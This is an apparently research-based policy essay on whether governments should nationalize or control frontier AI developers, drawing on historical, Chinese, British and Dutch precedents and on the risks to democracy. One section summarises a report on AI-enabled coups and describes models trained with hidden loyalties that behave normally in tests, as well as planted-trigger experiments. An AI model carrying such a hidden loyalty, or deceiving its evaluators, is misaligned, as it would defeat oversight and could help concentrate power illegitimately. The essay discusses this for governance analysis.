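Taking one data centre would be cheaper, but compensation would still exceed the rent due under the lease for that period. When the army took a warehouse from General Motors for a year in 1942, the company had to tear out its storage bins to make room. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1945 that compensation should reflect the market price of short-term occupation, including the cost of moving out, rather than just a year's share of a long lease. A developer forced out of a data centre could likewise claim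 the cost of moving its customers to other machines.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

The United States government has run a national communications network before. In summer 1918, telegraph workers threatened to strike against Western Union, which had dismissed union members and rejected a compromise from the government's wartime labour board. On 16 July Congress passed a resolution that let the president take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems in wartime (listed in a collection of communications laws on the NSA's website). President Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph lines on 1 August and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. Burleson had wanted the Post Office to own the lines for years, so the war was not his only reason for wanting control of them.

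Most of the companies' managers stayed, under contracts that protected AT&T's dividends. Burleson had expected a unified system to save money, but he introduced a charge for connecting new telephones and raised long-distance rates. State regulators objected and lost in the Supreme Court. Preventing strikes had been one of the main reasons for government operation, but in April 1919 telephone operators in New England walked out after months of waiting for a decision on their pay. They stopped most of the region's service for about six days and won a raise.

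Congress returned the lines at the end of July 1919. The war was over, customers blamed the government for higher prices, and the Republicans who had won Congress in November 1918 did not want to continue Burleson's experiment. Wages and prices were rising quickly everywhere, so that turbulent year is a poor test of public ownership. It does suggest that a government that takes over a network and keeps its managers may start receiving the complaints before it becomes any better able to run the system. Burleson also decided which newspapers the post would carry, and he had been refusing to carry socialist ones.

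### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Commission lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project from the army. Many scientists and legislators wanted civilians in charge, and many Americans believed strict secrecy could keep the bomb from other countries. Only the government could own plutonium and enriched uranium, or the plants that produced them in quantity. Information about making weapons or using nuclear fuel was automatically secret as soon as it was created.

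The monopoly was effective as a weapons programme. The United States had about ten bombs in 1946 and more than a thousand by 1953. The monopoly did not keep the secret, because Soviet spies had already taken much of it from the wartime project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Civilian progress was slower. A government reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, but private companies could not own a reactor or see most of the research needed to design one.

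By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union were both working on nuclear power stations. President Eisenhower wanted to offer civilian technology to friendly countries, and American companies wanted to invest. Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence in 1954 and own the fuel in 1964, but nuclear weapons remained government property. The Atomic Energy Commission was now both promoting the nuclear industry and regulating it. This conflict helped persuade Congress to abolish the commission in 1974 and create a separate safety regulator.

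The precedent that advocates of a government takeover of AI most often have in mind is the atomic monopoly, but the state had built the atomic industry, so it had no shareholders to compensate and no customers who might leave. Bomb material was also scarce and came from enormous plants, whereas someone can copy model weights in hours. The 1954 settlement is a more useful model than the monopoly before it. A government could keep custody of a few systems too dangerous to sell and license the rest, without owning companies that make products such as chatbots for insurance firms.

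### A plan for companies that fail

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors abandon them. They think this could happen because each model loses its value within months and competitors give away similar ones. A public agency resembling a national laboratory would then develop the models, while local or regional utilities would own the data centres and sell access at regulated prices. Their plan would end the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, exclude advertising revenue and restrict training to properly licensed data.

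Acting when the market values a company at almost nothing solves much of the compensation problem. The government could buy the company cheaply or bid for its models in bankruptcy court like any other buyer. It would need only money from Congress, not a seizure law. But company values had not fallen that far when they wrote. In June, Fortune reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue near $47 billion, though it called that profitability fragile.

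Staff would be the hardest asset to keep. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and tell anyone dissatisfied to go elsewhere. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier lab engineer writing as jhallard argues that the researchers who matter most have the most options. Many are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Each also has unwritten knowledge of why one training run worked and another did not. In the takeover he imagines, people first stop working late, then a few senior researchers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

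His scenario is about a healthy company under coercion, so it only partly applies to a bankrupt one. Employees whose shares are worthless have less to lose, and some might prefer a public mission. Paying them well would make them more likely to stay, and the contractors who run existing national laboratories can do that. Schneier and Sanders have still chosen the form of public ownership most likely to lose the employees who make the models valuable.

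Public owners would also need to secure computing power. One engineer describes laboratories with purchase commitments of tens of billions of dollars. A bankruptcy court can release a buyer from many such contracts, but the buyer then needs other machines, and much of the hardware belongs to cloud companies that have not failed. The comparison with electricity and water utilities is also weak, because a town needs its own water pipes but can use a data centre a thousand miles away, and chips become outdated much sooner than dams. A few large public computing centres seem more practical than hundreds of locally owned ones.

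The plan does not discuss model weights held abroad. Cloud companies run American models in European and Asian data centres, so copies of the weights are subject to other countries' laws. If the US government bought the whole company, it would normally acquire the rights to those copies. If it confiscated the company, as Ackerman proposes, foreign courts might refuse to recognise its claim to anything outside the United States, and a foreign government could keep the servers running. The government therefore has a practical reason to pay for the company, whatever the Constitution requires.

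Other developers would remain, since Google has other income and Chinese companies would keep publishing models. A public laboratory that gave up the race could still offer a useful service, but it would not stop the others from racing. To stop them, the government would have to regulate every developer or control the supply of chips, which is much more than rescuing two failed companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is mainly about safeguards for a state-run project, observes that reserving enough computing power for the project could amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere, without formal nationalization.

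The plan would be hard to justify as protection for elections under the third question of the proportionality test, because inspection and a public model like Switzerland's are both milder measures. The case for a public purchase is stronger if a failing company holds a model as dangerous as Mythos. Creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, so the government would have good reason to buy them itself, or at least to choose the buyer.

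## State control of private technology firms in China, Britain and the Netherlands

A government can run much of a private company's business without buying it. China does this routinely. In 2025, Britain did it to a steelworks and the Netherlands to a chipmaker, both Chinese-owned. The two European cases are recent evidence of what happens when officials intervene in a private company, although neither government was trying to protect an election.

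### How China steers its AI developers

Chinese officials can influence AI developers before they launch a product. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any public chatbot capable of influencing opinion and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions on risks such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of acceptable questions, including some about China's political system, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics. Apps that use a model somebody else has filed go through a simpler registration procedure.

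The regulator had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024. In practice, filing works as a licence, though it covers services offered to the public in China and does not obviously stop a company from publishing its model's weights.

Officials can also influence developers through access to computing power. Some cities issue vouchers that pay part of a developer's computing bill. According to the Cairo Review, China's latest five-year plan also provides for the state to buy and lease computing services and to monitor and distribute capacity nationally, while state-owned companies expand their data centres. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so developers have good reason to stay on good terms with whoever allocates them.

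Much of the Chinese state's other control over technology firms is informal. Officials issue "administrative guidance", which a company can in theory ignore, but the same officials may decide its next licence. In September 2025, for example, the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Communist Party also expects any workplace with three or more Party members to form a branch, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. In a private company, the branch has no legal vote on training or releasing AI systems. It can report to the Party and relay its priorities to the company, but outsiders can rarely tell how much this affects decisions.

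Special management shares give the state a formal position inside a company. In 2021 an investor owned by several state bodies bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Like the American golden share in US Steel, the stake matters for the rights it carries and hardly for its income. State bodies also make ordinary investments. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into the model developer Zhipu.

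The clearest recent case of limits on founders is Manus, which makes an AI agent. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review in January 2026. In March, the press reported that officials had told two of the founders not to leave China, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase. Officials did this without owning any of Manus. Moving the company's headquarters had not ended their power over people who had come back to China.

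### Why Beijing has little need to seize a laboratory

The Cairo Review calls this system "state steering" and argues that it makes nationalization mostly unnecessary. China wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and it relies on private developers that need commercial customers and room to experiment, as well as the elite researchers whom a takeover might drive away. The essay identifies five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

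- A developer becomes strategically indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model contributes to a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, widespread unrest or political information that officials cannot contain.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to computing power.
- An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities.
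- Developers escape control over computing by using foreign data centres or foreign capital.

Even then, according to the essay, officials would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory government access, control over computing and limits on foreign use of the models. Formal nationalization would come only if those measures failed.

The Manus case fits this account, since officials stopped a sale and left the company in private hands. The argument explains why Beijing sees no need to own the developers, but it does not show that they have much independence, because a company that never receives a harsh order may have learned to anticipate what officials want. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work. This is disputable, because a senior American official told reporters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military, although the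 official published no proof.

Of the conditions the essay lists for either country, only the one about unrest and political information concerns political stability. In China, that means the stability of one party's rule. A filing test that protects the ruling party from criticism would fail the first question of the proportionality test, because its aim is not legitimate in a democracy. The procedure could still suit a democracy if the filing tests covered only dangers such as hacking, as Amodei proposes.

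### Britain's takeover of a steelworks it did not own

The Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). By spring 2025 Jingye said the Scunthorpe plant was costing it around £700,000 a day, and it stopped ordering raw materials for the blast furnaces. The government had tried and failed to agree on a rescue. Civil Service World's *British Steel* describes a letter in which the department's senior official noted that a delay could cause irreversible damage, because a blast furnace that cools down may never work again.

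The UK Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, an emergency law, the same day. American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) compares the Act's powers to those Parliament granted during the banking crisis of 2008. A minister can use them if a steelmaker in England has stopped using certain assets, or might stop, and keeping those assets in use is in the public interest. The minister can then direct the company to hire people, make payments, appoint officers or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings. Every direction must serve "the continued and safe use of the specified assets".

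If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company itself could do. Officials can enter the site by force and run it. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The government can recover its expenses from the company or its corporate group, and it may set up a compensation scheme but does not have to. The owner keeps the shares, and the Act has no expiry date.

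UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026), a written ministerial statement, records that ministers promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* objects that the directions amount to "disguised legislation", because a minister can impose new duties on a company without a vote.

The government estimated that the emergency powers would cost up to £195 million a year, according to SteelOrbis' *UK steel lifeline under Special Measures Bill* (2026). By March 2026 the state was spending about £1.3 million a day on the plant, according to the National Audit Office figure in The Chemical Engineer's *British Steel is now owned by the public*, which would be about £475 million over a full year. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but the government was clearly paying far more than it had expected to keep open a business it did not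 own.

In May 2026 ministers said they had failed to agree a sale with Jingye (MLex, 2026), and introduced a bill to nationalize steel companies. The bill became law on 15 July. Ministers took British Steel into public ownership overnight, under regulations that came into force before Parliament saw them. A minister apologised for this the next day and said that an independent valuer would decide the compensation, which "could be nil" (Hansard, *British Steel*, 2026). Jingye called the British offer "virtually zero" and demanded full compensation for its losses (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). It was still pressing this demand in late August (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

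The government controlled the company without owning it for 15 months. The arrangement was never stable, because the government paid the costs and made the decisions while Jingye held the shares and had no reason to invest. This problem would not have arisen in a short emergency.

### Britain's power over sales

Britain also has a permanent law that covers AI companies. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 created a "screening mechanism" for investments, in the words of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *National Security and Investment Bill European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum*. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company in a sensitive field, including AI, must get approval first. Ministers can attach conditions, block the purchase or, up to five years later, reverse a deal that nobody told them about.

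The law also covers technology sold or licensed separately from a company. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing design to a Chinese firm. They could presumably block a sale of model weights too. But the power depends on a transaction, so if a developer's owners stay the same, ministers cannot use this Act to inspect its models or delay a launch.

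### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that cars and household electronics need in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order against Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law of 1952. No minister had used the law before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

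The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives the official reason for the order against Nexperia: "serious governance shortcomings" that threatened Europe's access to important technology. Officials feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving knowledge, money and production capacity out of the company. The order allowed ordinary production to continue but barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year. It also let the minister block or reverse harmful decisions.

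Karremans kept the order secret because it was commercially sensitive. He published a statement only after the order leaked on 12 October, as he admitted two days later in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

A court intervened separately. The day after the order, some of Nexperia's board members accused Zhang of favouring related Chinese companies and went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. According to AMS Advocaten's *Nexperia*, the court acted within hours, before hearing Wingtech's side. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and put Wingtech's shares under an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the state had no part in this.

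China retaliated on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting certain chips. The ban was very effective because Nexperia finishes about 70% of its products in China. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of shortages. China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order after seven weeks. Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of equipment or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In a debate in the Dutch lower house, Laurens Dassen of the party Volt pointed out that the minister had told a newspaper "I would do it all again" less than a week before the suspension.

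The dispute continued after the suspension because the court's measures remained in place. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld them and ordered an investigation of Nexperia, which covers conflicts of interest and the company's dealings with the Dutch government, according to the law firm CMS. These rulings are about how Nexperia's managers behaved and do not settle whether the minister's order was lawful.

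The company has split in practice. The court-appointed officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia has sued Wingtech, its parent, for $2 billion in damages (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

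On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in the Dongguan case, one of which demanded all of Nexperia's shares for free. It also let the officials look for new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports, from Wingtech's filings, that disobeying the order could cost Wingtech up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. Each court can enforce its decisions only against people and property within its reach, so Nexperia may stay divided regardless of who has the better legal case.

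### What European property law requires

Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of companies as well as individuals. The European Court of Human Rights first decides what kind of interference has occurred. It calls the interference deprivation if the state takes the property away, and control of use if the owner keeps the property but the state restricts what can be done with it. Both need a clear legal basis, a public purpose and a fair balance between the public's interest and the owner's.

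Compensation depends heavily on this classification. A state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, and may pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. There is no general right to payment for control of use, although a lack of payment can tip the balance against the government. An order to delay a model's release would almost certainly count as control of use. A British-style power to run a developer's data centres is harder to classify. In *Papamichalopoulos v Greece* (1993), the navy had occupied private land for decades while the owners kept legal title, and the Court treated this as expropriation in fact. If a government held a model's weights and made every decision about them, a court could reach the same conclusion even if the developer kept legal title.

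Under *Lithgow*, payment can fall below market value. It can be zero if the property has no value without the state's help. When Britain nationalized the bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank received no government support, and he valued the shares at zero. In *Grainger v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint. Britain could cite that decision against Jingye, whose steelworks was losing money every day, but it would be little use against the owners of an AI developer that private investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

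Foreign owners may be entitled to more than domestic owners. The article refers to the general principles of international law, which the Court applies only to foreigners, and investment treaties can add rights. Jingye has started consultations under a 1986 treaty between Britain and China that lets investors take disputes over the amount of compensation to international arbitrators. Britain has no such treaty with the United States, so an American AI company would depend more on the Convention and on pressure from the US government.

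National courts differ in what they can do about a violation. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with the Convention, which puts political pressure on the government to change it, and they can overturn regulations and ministers' decisions, as the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* explains. Dutch judges can refuse to apply a statute if it conflicts with a treaty. In practice, judges defer heavily to governments on security. In 2024 the High Court in London rejected a challenge from LetterOne, an investment company that ministers had forced to sell a broadband business under the 2021 Act.

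The British Steel intervention would probably pass the proportionality test at the start, because negotiations had failed and the furnaces could have gone cold within weeks. The Dutch order is more doubtful, because within a day a court had removed the executive who worried the minister, at the request of the company's own directors. That looks like the milder measure the test requires. Karremans could not be sure on 30 September that the judges would act, but after they did, he had much less reason to keep a year-long freeze in force.

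### Which lessons carry over to an AI developer

| | China | Britain: British Steel | Netherlands: Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a chatbot to the public; otherwise officials' judgement | Risk that a steelmaker stops using important assets | Fear of losing technology and chip production |
| Legislative approval | Standing rules, many written by agencies | New law, passed in one day | Law of 1952; the minister told parliament after two weeks |
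| Court review | Limited, since the courts answer to the Communist Party | Judges can review directions but not strike down the Act | Judges can review the order; a separate court case dealt with the managers |
| Duration | Permanent | No expiry date; 15 months before nationalization | One year at most; suspended after seven weeks |
| Retaliation abroad | None comparable, since the developers are mostly domestic | Chinese anger and a compensation claim | Chinese export ban; asset freeze by a Chinese court |

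Suppose the British government wanted to stop Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company, from releasing a dangerous model. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 would not help, because Google bought the laboratory in 2014 and no new sale is taking place. Parliament could pass an emergency law in a day, as it did for the Scunthorpe steelworks, and ministers could give orders to the London staff under threat of prison. But model weights, unlike a blast furnace, can be copied, and if copies were on servers in the United States, Google could still release the model from California.

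The Dutch had the same problem, because the order gave the minister power over a head office in Nijmegen but not over the factories in China. The US government could also retaliate. It has already used export controls to cut foreigners off from an American model, and British hospitals or banks might rely on the next model it restricts. A government that hosts only part of a developer's business should therefore expect to control only that part, and may face retaliation for doing so. The United States is better placed to take control because the leading developers have their headquarters and much of their computing there, although they depend on chips from Taiwan.

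Freezing a chipmaker's assets for a year may do limited harm if customers want the same parts next year, but an AI developer that could not change its models, staff or computing contracts for a year would fall badly behind, and its researchers could leave for a rival. An AI version of these powers would need to be limited to days or weeks and to one model. The British requirement that every direction serve a stated purpose would be worth copying, though the purpose would be "safe isolation" or something similar instead of continued use.

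The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam may be the most useful precedent. If a chief executive began using a powerful model to build up personal power, the developer's directors could ask judges to suspend him, without giving a minister control of the company. The Amsterdam judges acted within hours. But they acted because insiders complained, and the proceedings exist to correct mismanagement. A chatbot that secretly helped one candidate might be good for the company, so the directors could have no complaint to bring to court.

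## Whether state control would itself endanger democracy

A government that takes control of an AI system to protect elections could also use it to interfere with them. The last premise of the argument for control is that the state would do better than the company, and the final step of the proportionality test is to weigh the gain against the harm. Both depend on how likely officials are to misuse the system and whether anyone could stop them.

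### Why governments need people to cooperate

A leader who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to close the polling stations, officials to issue the orders, and police to deal with the crowds. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money, workers across the country went on strike, and he gave up after four days.

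In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. The legislators voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Police, officials and soldiers have the power to refuse orders because the state needs their work, and AI could do much of that work. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and perhaps twice as many informers to watch a population of 16 million. A language model can read every message a wiretap collects, which would leave fewer employees who could resign in protest. Ministries could also process arrests, dismissals and benefit cuts with far fewer staff. Soldiers are harder to replace because that also requires large numbers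 of drones or robots.

Taxpayers have a slower kind of influence, because a government that lives on taxes needs people to keep working, while one that lives on oil can neglect them more easily. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. If the link is real, a state that drew most of its income from a few AI companies might become less democratic for the same reason. Taxing private developers could create the same dependence as owning them.

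A leader with very capable AI would still need people to run the data centres and supply the chips, but a few hundred engineers are easier to bribe, replace or frighten than an army and a civil service.

### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It describes three routes: AI systems loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

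A head of government could openly require the army and the ministries to use AI that obeys whoever is at the top. Each purchase might look like a sensible way to save money. Once the systems had replaced enough staff, few people would be in a position to refuse an unlawful order from the leader. This route suits a government much better than a company, because a chief executive who relies on obedient AI has fewer employees who might resign or alert the press but still has no army. Giving the government power to retrain models would make the route easier, because officials could remove the refusals that developers build in.

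Only someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, making it behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests when it mattered. The army might then install the model without knowing. If the developer used the model to help build its successors, the loyalty could spread to them. This could happen at least as easily under private control as under state control, because a company can sell the same model to many parts of a government. Anthropic's experiments with planted triggers suggest that such behaviour is hard to remove, although the planted behaviour was much simpler than loyalty to a person. A state laboratory would have the same weakness, and its secrecy would exclude many outsiders who might notice a hidden loyalty.

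Exclusive access gives a few people control of a system far more capable than anyone else's. They could run thousands of copies to plan operations, find software flaws and design weapons, without recruiting human experts who might object. A private developer has some of this advantage between finishing a model and releasing it, but competitors have usually caught up within months. A government that merged the leading laboratories, or banned all but its own, would remove those competitors. Davidson and his co-authors therefore advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary, and to build protections against a coup into any plan for one.

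Nobody is known to have attempted a coup by any of these routes, so the report's case consists of reasoning about what people could do. It is most convincing about loyal systems, which require only obedient software and enough staff cuts. Exclusive access would require a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, and no developer is known to have had such a lead.

### Evidence from newspapers and television

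No government has run a frontier AI developer for long enough to study the effects. The closest evidence comes from the press and broadcasting, where states have owned some outlets and left others private for decades.

Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2001), in *Who Owns the Media?*, identified who controlled the five largest daily newspapers and the five largest television stations in each of 97 countries in 1999. They traced each outlet's shareholdings to an ultimate owner with at least 20% of the votes at every link in the chain. On average, the state controlled about 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations.

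They then used regressions to estimate how state ownership related to other outcomes, holding constant a country's income per head, its degree of autocracy and the state's role in the rest of the economy. Where the state owned more of the press, citizens tended to have fewer rights and governments to be less effective and more corrupt. Many of these relationships were statistically significant for newspapers, but most were not for television or radio. The political harm also appeared greater in autocracies, which have fewer other checks on the government.

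An example from Ukraine shows how media ownership can affect an election. Monitors found that a state-owned channel gave the incumbent president 51% of its coverage of the first round, and three-quarters of that coverage was positive. STB, a private channel, gave him 23%, of which 40% was positive. But Inter, another private channel, whose three owners included the deputy speaker of parliament, was almost as biased as the state channel.

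Djankov and his co-authors suggest that state television may do less harm because private newspapers keep it in check, and outcomes were worse where the state owned both. By analogy, a public AI model should be less dangerous alongside private ones than as a monopoly. But the support for this is weak, because when they grouped countries by the state's share of the market, they found no clear pattern for press freedom or political rights.

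The study cannot show that state ownership caused the bad outcomes. A government that wants to silence critics may buy newspapers and restrict rights at the same time, and a general measure of autocracy will not fully capture that intention. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge this. Their categories also obscure the important difference between ownership and control. They count both the BBC and a television station run directly by Myanmar's army as state-owned. They count Singapore's leading newspapers as family-owned, even though the government had to approve the holders of shares carrying 200 votes each.

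*Funding Democracy* (Neff and Pickard, 2021) studied that difference by comparing public broadcasters in 33 countries. It used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates elections, government, participation, political culture and civil liberties on a scale up to 10. Its rank correlations compare the order of countries on two measures. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means no relationship.

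| Measure | Correlation with the Democracy Index |
|---|---|
| Public broadcasters' total funding per head | 0.75 |
| GDP per head | 0.73 |
| Public funding per head | 0.68 |
| Public broadcasters' audience share | 0.38 |
| Public money as a share of their funding | 0.18 |

Healthy democracies tended to have well-funded public broadcasters, while the share of the money that came from the state made little difference. Norway's broadcaster got 96% of its money from public funds and Botswana's got 100%. But Norway had all five of the legal protections that Neff and Pickard looked for, such as a board separate from the managers, and Botswana had none.

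Of those protections, only funding set for several years at a time had a significant relationship to the overall democracy index and to all five of its parts. Such funding could plausibly protect journalists, because setting the budget every year gives a government more chances to punish critical coverage. Benson, Powers and Neff, in *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, reached a similar conclusion about 12 democracies, and also stressed legal charters that limit partisan influence.

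But only seven of the 33 countries had multiyear funding, and all seven were rich. The regression compared the five protections with one another and did not control for income, so secure funding may just be common in wealthy, long-established democracies. Neff and Pickard also left out authoritarian states, as well as Hungary and Poland, where politicians had put public media under heavy pressure. The Democracy Index also includes media freedom, so some correlation was likely from the start.

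Despite these limits, the two studies are compatible. State ownership of media looks harmful across a sample that includes Turkmenistan, where the president officially owned every newspaper, but harmless or beneficial among democracies with independent broadcasters. The most important factor is probably who can dismiss the managers and cut the budget. The same would apply to a state AI laboratory.

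Public media can lose their independence quickly, however. About ten weeks after Poland's October 2015 election, the new government had passed a law that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' boards and let a minister choose their successors. In the United States, federal support for public media was about $1.60 a person each year until 2025, according to Pressing Issues' *Public Media Isn't Optional for Democracy*. That year Congress cancelled money it had already approved for the next two years. Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, observes that the capture of a country's public media comes before wider restrictions on its society.

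Media ownership is also an imperfect guide to AI. Bias on television is easier to spot than bias in a chatbot's private answers, and AI can be used to read intercepted messages or do the work of a ministry, which a television station cannot. The studies therefore provide evidence about the danger of state propaganda but little about the danger of a coup.

### Removing a president or a chief executive

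Leaving AI with private companies also concentrates power. A chief executive who controls a powerful model never has to win an election, and the company has no internal court that can overrule him. One way to compare this danger with that of state control is to ask who can remove the person in charge, and how fast.

| Person in control | Who can remove them | Fastest removal | What could prevent it |
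|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with most of the votes, as at Meta | Nobody inside the company | Months or years, through the courts | The founder's own votes |
| Chief executive under an independent board | The directors | Hours | Staff and investors who want the executive back, as at OpenAI |
| Prime minister | Parliament or the governing party | Days | A loyal majority |
| US president | Voters, or Congress by impeachment | Weeks in theory; otherwise up to four years | 34 of the 100 senators |
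| Head of a state AI agency | Usually a president or minister | Hours | A president who wants the head to stay |

A company with an independent board does best on speed, and a company whose founder controls the votes does worst. But both kinds of company face a stronger power outside themselves. If a company's owner rigs a chatbot, prosecutors can investigate him, regulators can fine the company and customers can leave. A national government has no comparable power above it. Its own courts and legislature have to restrain it, and they depend on officials to carry out their decisions. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months after he declared martial law, but its ruling would have had little effect if the police had kept following his orders.

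A company strong enough to defy the state would have no outside check. Private control would then be the worse danger, because the owner would not answer to voters or the police. A government with the same system might also ignore courts and elections, but it would at least start out subject to them. No existing developer is close to having that kind of power, so for now a company's abuse of AI is easier to correct than a government's.

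A government could misuse an AI system it controls without staging a coup. A judge has already found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Any new power also passes to the next administration, as David Sacks warned. European property law may entitle the former owners to compensation, but it does not stop a government from using their system against voters.

Researchers who have compared possible AI projects also worry about this. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in a harmful regime as high for a US national project and medium for lightly regulated companies. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious or careless people as low under a national project and high under light regulation. Belfield ranks a national project below private companies on resistance to misuse by whoever runs the system, including misuse that erodes democracy, but above them on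 legitimacy, security and safety. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a government takeover would replace one danger with another.

How much state control endangers democracy depends on which powers the government gets. Inspectors can harass a company, and officials with a veto can block a model for political reasons, but neither power gives the government a system to use against its opponents. It gets such a system if it holds the weights, directs their use or appoints the managers.

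The risk also depends on how long state control lasts. Suppose that in each year a government held the only frontier system, there was a 1% chance that a leader would use it to stay in power illegally. Over ten years the chance would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, while over a single month it would be less than 0.1%. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would differ greatly between countries. But a successful coup might be permanent, so even a chance of a few percent would weigh heavily against a takeover at the last step of the proportionality test. A takeover makes democracy safer only if it reduces the risk of private abuse by more than it increases the risk of state abuse.

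### Safeguards and how they could fail

**Legislative authorisation.** A law that says who may take control of a system, when and for what purpose stops a leader from acting alone and gives judges rules to enforce. It works only if legislators know what they are approving. Belfield points out that the US government put much of the Manhattan Project's money into an account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Legislators must also be free to refuse. In March 1933, the German parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval, but the authorities had already arrested many opposition members or driven them into hiding.

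An expiry date prevents an emergency power from outlasting the emergency through neglect. But Germany's 1933 Enabling Act had one, and a parliament under Nazi control renewed it in 1937. Renewal can also become routine in a healthy democracy. American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. When government control of an AI system expires, officials should have to delete their copies of the weights, because a copy remains useful after the legal authority has ended. Outsiders would find it hard to check that no copy was left.

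**Split custody of the weights.** A government can encrypt an AI system's weights and divide the key among several holders, so that no one person can unlock the file. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If two holders are required, a computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, then gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Curves of a higher degree can require more holders.

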